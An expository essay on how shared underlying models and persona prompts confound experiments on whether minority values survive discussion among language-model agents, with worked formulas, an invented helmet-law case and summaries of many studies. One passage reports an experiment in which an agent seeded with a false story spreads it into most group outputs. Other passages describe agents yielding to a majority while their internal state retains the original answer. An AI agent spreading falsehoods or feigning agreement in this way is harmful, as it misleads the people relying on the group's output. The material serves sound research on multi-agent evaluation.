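# Shared models and persona prompts as confounds in experiments on minority values among AI agents

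## What a minority-value experiment is and why a shared model complicates it

A minority-value experiment puts several language-model agents in a group, gives a few of them a value position that most of the group lacks, and records what happens to that position after the group talks or votes. An agent is a running copy of a language model with its own instructions and its own view of the conversation. The underlying model is the trained model the agent runs on, such as GPT-4.1 or Llama 3.1. The persona prompt is the text that describes who the agent is or what it values.

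The results matter because people now propose using such groups for real work. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) discusses plans to have agents speak for people missing from a policy consultation and to simulate citizens' assemblies. If minority positions vanish whenever agents talk, those plans have a serious defect. But in most of these experiments, all the agents run on the same underlying model (a single-model group) and only their prompts differ. Any agreement they reach may therefore reflect the model or the prompts and have little to do with minorities.

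### How such an experiment runs

The designer picks an issue with no agreed right answer and writes each agent a persona prompt containing a value position, called the agent's assigned value. An agent is in the minority if fewer than half of the group's members hold its position, whether assigned or measured. Each agent usually answers once alone, then reads what the others wrote and answers again, for a few rounds. At the end the designer measures survival, which is whether agents still hold the minority position or whether it still appears in the group's output.

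Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, offer a worked example. They define each agent by its underlying model, a partial set of facts about the issue, and a starting stance of yes or no. Their issues include 710 everyday moral disputes from Reddit on which human annotators had failed to agree. The agents talk for three rounds, and after each round a language model acting as judge labels every agent's stance. Wan and colleagues then compute the entropy of the stances,

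H = −Σ p(θ) log p(θ),

where p(θ) is the share of agents taking stance θ. In a group of five, a four-to-one split gives about 0.50 with natural logarithms, and unanimity gives 0. The number carries no direction, though. If the lone dissenter wins over three of the others, the split is again four to one and the entropy is again 0.50. A designer who cares about survival has to record which agents hold which position as well as how spread out the positions are.

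Whether the agents talk or only vote also matters. *Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2025), a software library for simulated groups, takes its definition of deliberation from political theory, in which people communicate with one another and weigh preferences, values and interests on a matter of common concern. Aggregation combines separate answers, typically by a vote, and requires no discussion. A minority answer can disappear in either process. A majority vote drops it from the output even if the dissenting agent never changes it, whereas in deliberation the agent may start giving a different answer.

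Some designs mix the two. *Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) has three agents argue for one policy option each. Seven evaluators with assigned values then read the whole debate and rank the options without seeing one another's rankings. Anyone judging a published result needs to know at which stage the minority value disappeared.

### An invented case

In a hypothetical experiment, five copies of one model discuss whether a city should make cycle helmets compulsory for adults. Persona prompts tell four of the agents to put public safety first and the fifth to put personal liberty first. When asked separately, the four answer yes and the fifth answers no. After two rounds of discussion, the fifth agent writes that autonomy matters but that a modest rule is a fair compromise, and all five end up prioritizing safety. The experimenter reports that minority values do not survive deliberation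 among AI agents.

The transcript fits that conclusion. It also fits each of these explanations:

- Social pressure: the fifth agent saw four others disagree and gave way to the number.
- Better arguments: the case for helmets was strong enough to move the agent even if a single speaker had made it.
- The model's default position, meaning the answer, or spread of answers, that the underlying model gives when it has no persona. If that answer is yes, the fifth agent may have drifted back to it.
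- A persona that never took hold: the opening "no" came from a word or two in the prompt, and the reasoning beneath it was already the model's usual reasoning.
- Random change of answer: models sample their words, so the same agent can answer differently when asked twice. With a single minority agent, one such flip is the whole result.

Several of these can operate in the same run, and the transcript will rarely show which ones did. An agent that writes "you have persuaded me" may only be stating the majority's answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) tested this on factual questions that require an intermediate fact. When agents gave in to the majority, the researchers could still detect the intermediate fact behind the original answer in the model's internal state, though they caution that this does not show the agent believes it. They also found that a small detail of the protocol can make a large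 difference. The model Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89% when it could not. If the same held for value questions, whether the liberty agent gives in could depend on whether the designer lets it see its first "no".

Agents that share a model can start out with similar views, but persona prompts can produce real differences between them, so an experimenter cannot assume either outcome. Flechtner had groups of five agents fill in surveys from real citizens' assemblies before and after discussion. Without personas, the agents' opening answers were only about a third as far apart as those of the human participants (a mean distance of about 6.5 against 18.8). Flechtner describes any agreement such a group reaches as "convergence among the already-similar". In a small pilot, Flechtner then wrote personas from clusters of real survey answers,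 and the opening distance rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human figure.

*12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) gives an example of random change. It restaged a film's jury deliberation with language models and reports that doubt among the agents grew through sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, rather than through argument as in the film.

### Why the shared model is a confound

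A confound is another factor that changes together with the factor under study and could produce the same result by itself. If a trial gives a new drug only to young patients and an old drug only to elderly ones, age is a confound because young patients may recover faster whichever drug they take.

In the helmet case, the factor under study is being outnumbered. Suppose that the underlying model, with no persona, answers yes nine times out of ten. The liberty agent is then both the only agent in the minority and the only one prompted to speak against the model's default. The experiment can't separate these two conditions, even if it is run a thousand times, because they overlap in every run. This is an easy mistake to make, because designers looking for a minority value tend to pick an unusual one, which the model is likely to voice seldom unless prompted.

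A little algebra makes the problem exact. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, models each agent's choice as the joint product of conformity, the model's own bias and sampling noise. For a yes-or-no issue with no correct answer, where every agent sees every other, the model reduces to

log-odds of "yes" = 2(λS + b) / T.

Here λ is the strength of conformity, S is the number of peers saying yes minus the number saying no, b is the bias toward yes, and T is the noise. The liberty agent has four peers saying yes, so S is 4. With T = 1, an agent with some conformity and no bias (λ = 0.5, b = 0) has log-odds of 4 for saying yes, and so does an agent with no conformity and a strong bias (λ = 0, b = 2). Both say yes about 98% of the time. If the persona influenced the agent's answers, it would add a push toward no, which is a third unknown in the same sum.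 We can't separate the effects of conformity, bias and persona by observing the agent at only one value of S.

Separating conformity from bias requires varying S. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, did this by placing copies of one model on a grid. Each copy saw the yes or no states of its four neighbours, in every mix from all against to all in favour, and answered which state it would like to have. In all three small open models tested, bias far outweighed the neighbours' influence. For Llama 3.1 8B at the lowest temperature, the fitted bias was about 2.8 and the influence about 0.35 per neighbour. With those values, a copy would still give the favoured answer about 94% of the time when all four neighbours held the other one. De Nobili concludes that in this regime many agreeing copies are no stronger evidence than one copy asked many times.

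That experiment used only labels, with no issue or arguments, so it is poor evidence about how a large model weighs liberty against safety. The balance also differs between models. Okawa estimated conformity from debates on a gender-stereotype task and found DeepSeek V3 strongly conformist and the GPT models slightly contrary. Still, De Nobili's grid shows that agents can reach near-unanimity with very little influence on one another, which is the possibility that matters for the helmet case.

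Sela uses the term "artificial consensus" for cases where agents with different assigned values end on the same option, and it identifies two main causes. The first, shared inductive bias, arises because copies of one model have the same training data, preference tuning and habits of reasoning, so the agents remain "the same reasoner asked to wear different hats". The second, debate capture, occurs when the majority's arguments persuade agents with minority values to abandon the viewpoint their prompts assigned. Sela found less concentration on one option when each evaluator role ran on a different model, which suggests that shared bias causes much of the convergence. Debate capture is harder to identify in that design. The evaluators never saw one another's rankings, so they could not be swayed by how many others preferred an option, and any capture had to come from the text of the debate.

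The model's default answer does not always become the group's majority. Wan and colleagues asked the underlying model each question directly and compared its answer with the group's final majority. The two matched in roughly 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, the type of issue and who could hear whom. A coin toss would match less often, but many groups still ended with a different majority.

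In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) even found groups that reversed their model's individual preference. They had copies of one model meet in pairs and rewarded them for choosing the same word. Single copies of Llama 3.1 leaned toward "straight" over "gay", yet groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". A game that rewards matching differs from a discussion of values, but the result is enough to reject the assumption that a group's verdict simply reflects its model's default.

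Peer influence is not a complete explanation either. In the classic models of opinion change, each person moves toward a weighted average of other people's views, so nobody can end up outside the group's starting range. If five agents rate their support for helmets between 20 and 60, averaging cannot take them to 75. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that some model families do leave the starting range.

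### Agreement on facts and agreement on values

Agreement, described so far as a problem, is the goal in much of the research on debate among agents, because the questions have known correct answers. If agents start with different answers to a sum and all end with the correct one, the discussion worked. Agreement can also be a test of reliability. *HCP-MAD* (2026) found that when two agents with different underlying models or reasoning set-ups independently reach the same answer, that answer is often correct.

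The case for convergence has limits even on questions with a correct answer, where success is clearly defined. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that accuracy often fell from one round of debate to the next and that groups of different models often settled on wrong answers. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) summarises a theoretical result by Choi and colleagues that, under certain symmetry assumptions, an agent's expected belief in the correct answer is the same before and after a round of debate. Under those assumptions, debate adds nothing on average to a simple vote.

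A value question has no answer key. Flechtner, following theorists of deliberation, takes the aim to be meta-consensus, a shared understanding of how the considerations bear on the options. The liberty agent and the safety agents could agree that the helmet question depends on how many injuries would justify restricting an adult's choice, and still answer it differently. A policymaker reading that exchange would learn where the trade-off lies. Sela counts convergence on such questions as a failure because five yes answers would hide the trade-off.

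I would be wrong to treat every change of mind as a loss, however.

In the citizens' assemblies that Flechtner used for comparison, the mean distance between people fell from 18.8 to 17.6, about 6%. Deliberation is meant to produce some movement. Convergence is a problem when it does not come from weighing reasons, and a survival rate alone cannot distinguish that kind of convergence from the kind that does.

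### When the minority survives

The same doubt applies to the opposite result. If the experimenter reruns the invented case with "never give up your principles" added to the fifth persona prompt, the liberty agent's final answer is now no. The experimenter reports that minority values are robust, but the run has shown only that the model follows instructions.

Some published prompts specify how readily an agent changes its mind. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), a study of factual questions, one agent's prompt forbids it to change its answer unless it finds a genuine logical error in its own reasoning, while another's describes it as sometimes swayed by confident-sounding arguments. These instructions largely determine which agent will yield before the discussion starts. Wan and colleagues likewise found that a "stubborn" persona kept stances from converging.

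Prompt wording can also push agents to give in. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) gave 80% of its agents a private objection to a policy and the goal of sharing their thoughts "while fitting in". The supporters' goal was to share their genuine support. When the objectors in such a group go quiet, they do so partly because the prompt told them to fit in.

A minority agent can also hold out because of its underlying model. The simulated jurors in *12 Angry AI Agents* mostly did not change their positions. The paper attributes this to the training that makes models safe for consumer use, and notes that Llama-4-Scout, which had a lighter version of that training, changed position more readily. If the helmet model's default had been liberty, the fifth agent would have been outnumbered four to one while arguing for the answer its underlying model gives anyway. Its holding out would then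 be very weak evidence of how minorities fare.

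## Deciding what the minority is supposed to represent

The question of how minorities fare is unclear until the designer says what the minority agent represents, because the same transcript supports a different conclusion under each interpretation. The liberty agent in the helmet case could represent a position that someone typed into a prompt, in which case the experiment tests whether the group's protocol carries that position through to the result. It could represent the people who oppose helmet laws, in which case the experiment tests a simulation of those people. Or it could represent a model's disposition, meaning a tendency from training to give the liberty answer without being prompted to.

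### An instruction in a prompt

Critics of persona experiments often say that the agent doesn't really hold its assigned value. That criticism doesn't matter if the minority is only meant to be an instruction. A protocol for collecting objections is faulty if it loses one, whether or not the agent holds the value behind it, just as a postal service is faulty if it loses test letters that nobody was waiting for.

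Some practical uses can be judged by their output alone, whether or not the personas accurately represent real people. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) describes a tool that listens to a discussion, generates personas of people missing from it, and shows the group what they might object to. It was tried with 19 students who were drafting questions for an expert panel at an assembly on campus sustainability. Several personas were owners of small local businesses worried about cost, and the students' recommended questions included some about small businesses. We can conclude that the concern reached the students without treating the personas as real shop owners. Ashkinaze and colleagues also judge their simulated focus groups by the text they produce, which people from the intended audience preferred to text from a single plain prompt in 75% of trials.

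The minority agent may lose only because one model plays every agent. If that model writes weak arguments for liberty and fluent ones for safety, the liberty agent will lose under almost any protocol, and the designer will blame the protocol for the model's weakness.

The reason minority answers disappear can depend heavily on the model. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) replayed 100 human group discussions of a logic puzzle, the Wason card selection task, using one agent per participant, each starting from that participant's answer. With a DeepSeek model in chat mode, 87% of the groups ended unanimous when agents could read one another's messages and 31% when they could not. In the same model's reasoning mode, the figures were 100% and 91%. A designer who ran only the reasoning mode might have blamed discussion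 for the loss of minority answers, even though nearly all the groups became unanimous without it. The puzzle has a correct answer that the model can work out alone, so we can learn little about values from these results.

I think both sides are right, but about different claims. If a city council plans to run this protocol on this model, the loss is a defect in the system it will use, whatever the cause. The broader claim that the protocol suppresses minority positions is justified only if the loss recurs with other models and when the agents swap values.

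### A human group

A student in Fulay and Roy's assembly worried that the tool could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices", and suggested that it raise missing points without presenting them as people. If the liberty agent is meant to represent real opponents of helmet laws, the designer has to show that it resembles them.

The best-known case for doing this comes from Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*. They gave GPT-3 first-person backstories built from the answers of real participants in American election surveys, then had it complete a sentence about how that person voted. They call the method silicon sampling. In simplified notation,

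P(V) = Σ P(V | B) P(B),

where V is a vote, B is a backstory, and the sum runs over all backstories. Internet text over-represents some kinds of people, so the researchers took P(B), the mix of backstories, from the survey and relied on the model only for P(V | B), how a person with that backstory votes. The method works only if the model gets P(V | B) right for each kind of person.

The correlation between the votes GPT-3 predicted and the participants' own votes was 0.90 for the 2012 election, 0.92 for 2016 and 0.94 for 2020. It was almost perfect among strong partisans but fell to 0.31, 0.41 and 0.02 among pure independents, who lean toward neither party. Argyle and colleagues point out that independents are hard for anyone to predict. But the result should still worry someone studying minorities, because the method did best with people whose profiles already strongly indicated how they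 would vote. The researchers also claim accuracy only for groups, whereas a five-agent discussion treats each agent as an individual.

Newer models show the same gap between groups and individuals. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models on two large surveys. When asked for a probability for each answer, the models closely matched the overall spread of American opinion. But none predicted an individual's answer better than a simple lookup table of what people with the same demographics usually say. On the World Values Survey data, which covered 63 countries, the models' single answers were 14 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table.

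Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, argue that such errors follow from how models learn. Online text seldom identifies its author, so a phrase like "a blind person" is at least as likely to come from someone writing about blind people as from a blind person. The model therefore learns how outsiders portray the group, which they call misportrayal. Training also rewards the most likely continuation, so the model leaves out less common views within a group, which they call flattening.

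They tested both ideas on four models with 3,200 human participants, some describing their own group and some imitating another. When asked what life is like for a person with impaired vision, the models gave answers significantly closer to the imitations than to the group's own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. When asked about immigration while playing such a person, GPT-4 wrote about not being able to fully see the crowds at the border. A minority agent prompted this way could lose an argument that a real member of the group would never have made.

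Those models date from 2023, but the flattening has persisted. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, divides the standard deviation of a model's simulated answers by that of real people's answers, so a score of 1 means the two vary equally. Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.22 before instruction training, and a version with the first stage of that training scored 0.59. The most accurate model, which Ziaei trained further on survey answers, scored between 0.70 and 0.87 for Western countries and 0.11 for Nigeria. With so little spread, a dissenting minority within Nigeria would barely exist in the simulation. Raising the sampling temperature to 1 hardly helped.

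Chen and colleagues describe their own finding as the opposite of flattening. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. They call the simulated population a caricature, in which identity dictates opinion. I don't think the two findings conflict. The measure is

η² = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups),

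and it rises when the variation within groups shrinks. Suppose that two equally large groups have average answers one point apart, and that answers within each group have a standard deviation of 1.5. Group membership then explains 10% of the variation. If the standard deviation falls to 0.5 and the averages stay put, it explains 50%. A model that flattens each group can therefore produce a caricature of the whole population, and agents built this way may start a discussion further apart than real people would.

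Whether models represent minorities worse than majorities is less clear. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) found that self-descriptions written for nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas were more stereotyped and less varied than those for other personas. On survey questions, however, Black personas came closest to the real group's opinions and White personas were furthest away. Wang and colleagues also found that, on the question about life in the group, answers for a White persona resembled outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons. A designer therefore can't infer the size of the error from a group's minority status and has to check each group on each issue.

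Simulated respondents can also get averages roughly right while misrepresenting how people differ. In a preregistered test, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found that simulated respondents ranked questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, but agreed with one another more than people did. They also reversed some group differences. For example, simulated Black respondents kept their windows open for less time than simulated White respondents, but the real difference was small and in the opposite direction.

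Richer profiles help. Ziaei cites work by Park and colleagues, who built agents from two-hour interviews. The agents reproduced participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

Even if each agent perfectly represented an individual person, a group of them could behave unlike a human group once they started talking. In the 45 of Shao's groups where every human participant had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended unanimous, compared with 85% of the agent groups in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode. Shao warns that minority survival in agent groups can be a misleading measure of what people would do. Shao also replayed five classroom discussions about the ethics of AI-assisted hiring, in which the agents held on to their opinions more stubbornly than the students had. Five groups are far too few to establish a pattern, but they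 show that we can't simply assume agents always conform too much and adjust the survival rate upward.

### A disposition of a model

Some experiments are about the models themselves. Suppose AI systems from several developers will negotiate on behalf of their users, and we want to know whether a value that only one system acquired in training will affect the outcome. This question makes sense even if the agents resemble no human group, but the value has to come from the model.

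A designer can train one agent's model toward liberty or choose a model whose default is already liberty. A simpler option is to ask a single model the question many times with no persona and pick out the rarer answers. If about one in ten answers opposes compulsory helmets, an agent that continues from one of those answers has a minority position that didn't come from a persona prompt. But the agent is still arguing for its own model's less likely answer, so the confound in the helmet case remains.

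*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that a model has values of its own. A language model computes which words are likely to come next. If the text so far describes a character, the likely continuation is what such a character would say. But a short description fits many characters. The model writes text consistent with what came before, narrowing the range with each new sentence rather than picking one character at the start.

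They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that has supposedly thought of an object answers yes or no until the player gives up, and then names something that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, because it had not chosen an object at the start.

"Put personal liberty first" is just as open to interpretation. It fits both a libertarian who never compromises and a moderate who accepts an occasional sensible rule. When the liberty agent accepts a fair compromise, the model may simply have continued the conversation as the moderate, without the agent changing its mind. If we regenerate the agent's last message, the model may answer as the libertarian instead, which is one way to understand the random changes of answer in the helmet case. On this account, when five agents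 share a model, a single simulator runs a separate script for each.

Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the base model, meaning one with no further training from human feedback, has no "true authentic voice". The chat models in most of these experiments, however, have had a good deal of that training. Ziaei's Llama results suggest that such training narrows the range of answers, which can leave a strong default. That default can affect the agent's answers whether we call it a real disposition or just the character that training made most likely, so the distinction matters little for the experiment.

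### When two agents hold different values

A difference in weights, the numbers a model learns in training, is the easiest to verify. It rules out one model arguing with itself, but models with different weights can still answer alike. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested 34 models by having them name words that start with a given letter, and even combinations of models varied less than people did. Agents with the same weights can also behave differently. Shao's chat and reasoning modes appear to share weights, yet the chat agents kept their assigned answers about twice as often as the reasoning agents.

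Resistance to argument is a poor test of whether an agent sincerely holds a value, because an agent told never to give up its principles will pass it. A person who sincerely values liberty may fail it by accepting the helmet law after hearing that other people bear part of the cost of head injuries. That person could still value liberty, since many versions of that value allow rules that prevent harm to others. Giving in because four others disagree is harder to reconcile with valuing liberty.

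I think the most useful standard is a stable difference in choices. An agent that values liberty should favour it even when the designer rewords the helmet question or asks about seat belts or sugar taxes, which its prompt never mentioned. An agent with a persona prompt could meet this standard, but the difference would then depend on the prompt. The designer can attribute the difference to the model only if it remains after the persona is removed. A rare "no" selected from one model's answers doesn't meet the standard, because the same model will usually say yes in a fresh conversation. Designers can still use it to test whether discussion eliminates an answer that the model would otherwise give one time in ten.

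Too much consistency is a warning sign if the agent stands for a person, because real people are less consistent. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a study by Shi and Haupt in which simulated philosophers' views on different questions were too strongly correlated.

| What the minority agent stands for | What the experiment could show | Evidence it requires |
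|---|---|---|
| An instruction in a prompt | Whether this protocol, on this model, carries an instructed position through | The agent states the position before discussion. A claim about the protocol in general also needs other models and swapped values. |
| A human group | Whether people in this minority would keep their position | Data from the real group on the same issue, covering both its range of views and what happens to them in discussion |
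| A disposition of a model | Whether a model's own tendency survives among agents that lack it | A difference in choices that persists without persona prompts. For a rare answer from one model, how often it appears before and after discussion. |

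## Measuring the model's default position

To tell whether a minority agent is arguing against its own model, a designer first needs to know how that model answers without a persona. In the helmet case, the designer asks the model whether the city should make helmets compulsory, using a fresh conversation each time and saying nothing in the prompt about who it is or what it values. The designer repeats the question many times, rewords it, reverses the order of the options, and collects some answers as forced choices and others as free text. This produces a distribution of answers, for example 78% yes, 15% no and 7% undecided, and shows how far it shifts when the form of the question changes.

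A single answer doesn't show how strong a model's default is. Suppose one model says yes 55% of the time and another says yes 95% of the time. At temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next word, both would answer yes. But at those rates, five unprompted copies of the first model would include at least one "no" about 95% of the time, compared with about 23% for five copies of the second.

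*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) asked each question 20 times in each setting. If the true share of yes answers is 90%, 20 answers give a standard error of about 7 percentage points and 100 answers give 3. Repeats reduce only the sampling noise. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) ran 1.35 million trials on ten models but uses the number of moral dilemmas, at most 18 per comparison, as its sample size, because further repeats don't show how a model would answer a different dilemma. After a few dozen repeats, a designer learns more from adding a new wording or issue than from repeating the same question.

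### How the form of the question changes the answer

When a model answers a yes-or-no question, it can favour a particular verdict, a particular word or an option's position on the page. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested for a tendency to agree and instead found a tendency to answer "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. In English, changing a neutral A/B question into a yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

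"Should the city make helmets compulsory?" could therefore understate a model's support for compulsory helmets, and "Should the city leave helmets optional?" could overstate it. Huang's remedy is to ask both and combine them. Let p₊ be the probability that the model favours compulsory helmets when "yes" expresses that view, and p₋ the probability when "no" expresses it. Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋,

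where z estimates the stance, from −1 (always against) to 1 (always in favour), and b is the pull of the word "yes". If the model says yes to the first question 70% of the time and no to the second 90% of the time, z is 0.6, which corresponds to favouring compulsory helmets 80% of the time. The value of b is −0.2, a mild pull toward "no". A designer who asked only the first question would have recorded 70%.

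The order of the options can matter just as much. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) had a GPT model choose between a 1% chance of a film star's kiss and a 1% chance of cash. The model chose the kiss in 100% of runs when the kiss came first and in 54% when it came second. When both prizes were certain, it always chose the kiss, whatever the order. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) shuffled the options in a large set of survey questions and found only small changes, with the ranking of the models unchanged. The two results are compatible because shifts on single questions can cancel out in an average over many, so option order could still skew an experiment on one issue.

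The order of the answer options is easy to reverse. The templates in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) list a scale for the importance of religion from "very important" to "not at all important" and in reverse, and have the model answer with either a number or the full text of the option.

Huang's results show why a designer should vary these features together. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode off, had an apparent yes-no bias of −0.91 on a scale that ends at −1. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21. GPT-5.6 Luna looked nearly unbiased at −0.08, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and varied everything else, it leaned toward the affirmative verdict by 0.42. Neutral labels don't remove that kind of bias, so a designer should word the question to propose each side of the issue equally often.

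These effects are largest when the model is close to undecided. Huang fits the curve

p± = σ((θ ± m) / s),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), θ is the stance measured on rating scales, m is the pull of the wording, and s is how gradually the answer changes as the stance does. With m and s both at 0.2, an undecided model (θ = 0) favours compulsory helmets 73% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other. A model with a firm stance (θ = 0.8) moves only from 99% to 95%. On an issue where the model is near its tie, the wording alone can determine which side counts as the default.

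The reasoning setting used to measure the default position should match the one the agents will use. Heavy reasoning brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias 0.70 closer to zero. A low-effort setting may change nothing, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low effort produced no reasoning on 96.5% of calls.

### Forced choices and free answers

A forced choice can make a model appear to have a default position when it barely has one. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models which of two values mattered more and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". Depending on the model, 48.2% to 100% of the answers were neutral. If the helmet model answers yes nine times out of ten when forced to choose, but usually answers "it depends" when allowed to, the liberty agent's "fair compromise" could be a return to the default rather than a concession to the group.

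Yet Huang found very little hedging. Asked to state in their own words what they would do in a dilemma, models committed to one side in 97.5% of 23,035 responses. Two judge models labeled the responses and agreed on the side whenever both considered a response committed. Huang asked for a decision and offered no neutral option, whereas Mahajan and colleagues offered one. Experiment designers should therefore record both the share of neutral answers when a neutral option is offered and the model's lean when it has to decide.

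Mahajan and colleagues also give a reason to take the neutral answers seriously. They compared each model's ranking of values in the abstract with the ranking implied by its forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when they let the model stay neutral on the abstract questions and based the ranking only on its decisive answers. Those preferences were apparently strong enough to carry over into concrete cases. When the dilemmas also offered neutral options, the correlation for many models fell to zero or below because few decisive answers were left.

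Researchers disagree about which way forced choice distorts values, according to *GYROval*'s (2026) summary. One study it cites found that multiple-choice answers were close to random after correcting for order and labels, and another found that closed and open formats gave fairly consistent results. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses both formats because rating scales make models easy to compare and free text is closer to how people use models.

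*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) measures instability as the share of items whose answer changes across three prompt templates. Applied to a set of 40 issues, the score is 0.3 if the model's answer changes on 12 of them. Those 12 are poor choices for an experiment that needs a known default.

### Asking in the setting of the discussion

The surrounding task can shift the default more than rewording does. Trhlik and colleagues had five models make over 1.2 million choices between pairs of options, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on traits such as culture and life expectancy. The country rankings differed significantly in 37% of the comparisons between two settings. All five models moved toward favouring richer countries with no context and moved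 the other way when writing a video script, so the bare question gave answers near one end of the range.

If the helmet agents will write as members of a city panel, the designer should measure the default with the panel instructions in place and only the value sentence removed. Also asking the question with no other instructions shows how much the panel setting affects the default.

### The DelibTrace study

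Wan and colleagues' framework, DelibTrace, has 1,044 news cases in addition to the 710 Reddit disputes, which all use the question "Is the author wrong?" For the news cases, GPT-5 picked articles as likely to divide readers and wrote a yes-or-no question for each. GPT-5 also split each background into short facts, sorted them into the partial sets that agents receive, and marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone judges the issue.

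Each group ran on a single model (GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5) and talked for three rounds. Agents read all the others in the fully connected structure, but only their immediate neighbours in the tree and the chain.

In one ethics case, a woman plans to stop reminding her boyfriend to renew his passport, even though he will miss their holiday. One agent starts by saying she is wrong and after three rounds describes itself as "more in the middle". The judge model can only label a stance yes or no, so the data record this agent as either fully reversed or unmoved.

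To work out the stance entropy of a four-to-one split, put its shares of 0.8 and 0.2 into the formula given earlier:

H = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.179 + 0.322 ≈ 0.50.

A five-to-nothing split has a single share of 1, so H is 0 because ln 1 = 0. An even split would give the maximum, ln 2 ≈ 0.69. In the GPT-4.1 groups, entropy fell steadily over the rounds in all three structures.

Facts disappeared along with the disagreement. By round three, the share of critical facts that still appeared in at least one agent's text had dropped by 21.7 to 72.4 percentage points. Individual agents' scores dropped by 60.5 to 84.8 points, but these drops overstate forgetting because mentioning facts learned from others also lowers an agent's score. The score is the number of assigned facts the agent still mentions, divided by the number of facts it was assigned or now mentions. The agent in the passport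 case started with six facts and ended with two of them plus one learned from others, so it scored 2/7, or 29%. Without the new fact, it would have scored 2/6, or 33%.

Rewriting alone explains some of the loss. When GPT-4.1 agents revised their news posts without reading anyone else's, the group lost 19.2 points of critical facts, compared with 67.8 in full discussion. A minority agent might therefore also change its answer because the facts supporting it have dropped out of the conversation. GPT-5 judged that the surviving facts would mislead a reader in 64.5% of ethics cases and 58.4% of news cases. On clear-cut ethics cases that a single model had judged correctly with all the facts, groups got 19.2% wrong.

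Wan and colleagues also gave one agent a false story and the stance opposite to everyone else's. The false story appeared in 58.9% of the final group outputs, although GPT-4.1 had recognised every such story as false when it saw the full article. In the most extreme setting, 82.4% of the other agents ended on the lone agent's side, so a minority of one can win over most of a group.

### Comparing the group with the model's direct answer

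The match rate is the share of cases in which a group's final majority agrees with the yes or no that its model gives directly after reading the full background. The Brier score also takes account of how the group divides:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)²,

where N is the number of cases, yᵢ is 1 if the model answered yes directly and 0 if it answered no, and pᵢ is the share of agents in the group saying yes. If the direct answer is yes, a group with four of five agents saying yes scores 0.04, and a unanimous no scores 1. Lower is closer.

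| Model | Structure | Ethics match | Ethics Brier | News match | News Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Fully connected | .734 | .198 | .742 | .224 |
| GPT-4.1 | Tree | .723 | .193 | .731 | .191 |
| GPT-4.1 | Chain | .756 | .179 | .752 | .181 |
| Gemini 3 | Fully connected | .676 | .228 | .587 | .237 |
| Gemini 3 | Tree | .697 | .208 | .658 | .222 |
| Gemini 3 | Chain | .706 | .200 | .648 | .224 |
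| Qwen 3.5 | Fully connected | .693 | .289 | .696 | .274 |
| Qwen 3.5 | Tree | .656 | .223 | .720 | .212 |
| Qwen 3.5 | Chain | .680 | .209 | .731 | .199 |

A group that always split evenly would get a Brier score of 0.25. On the ethics cases, the fully connected Qwen groups scored worse, at 0.289, even though they matched the direct answer about 69% of the time. This is probably because they tended to end unanimous. If every group had done so, the Brier score would equal the share of mismatches, 0.307, which is close to the actual score. A poor Brier score can therefore mean that groups are more unanimous, even if they follow the default just as often.

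Wan and colleagues conclude that consensus is anchored in the model's prior tendency. The match rates are consistent with that, but they need a baseline. If the model answers yes directly on a share q of the issues and groups end with a yes majority on a share r, unrelated answers would match at a rate of

qr + (1 − q)(1 − r).

The chance rate is 50% if both shares are 50%, and 68% if both are 80%. A 68% chance rate would put GPT-4.1's best result less than eight points above chance and Gemini's worst result below it. Wan and colleagues don't report a chance rate, and they count tied groups as yes, which could raise r. A designer can estimate the chance rate by comparing each group's verdict with the model's direct answer to a different, randomly chosen issue.

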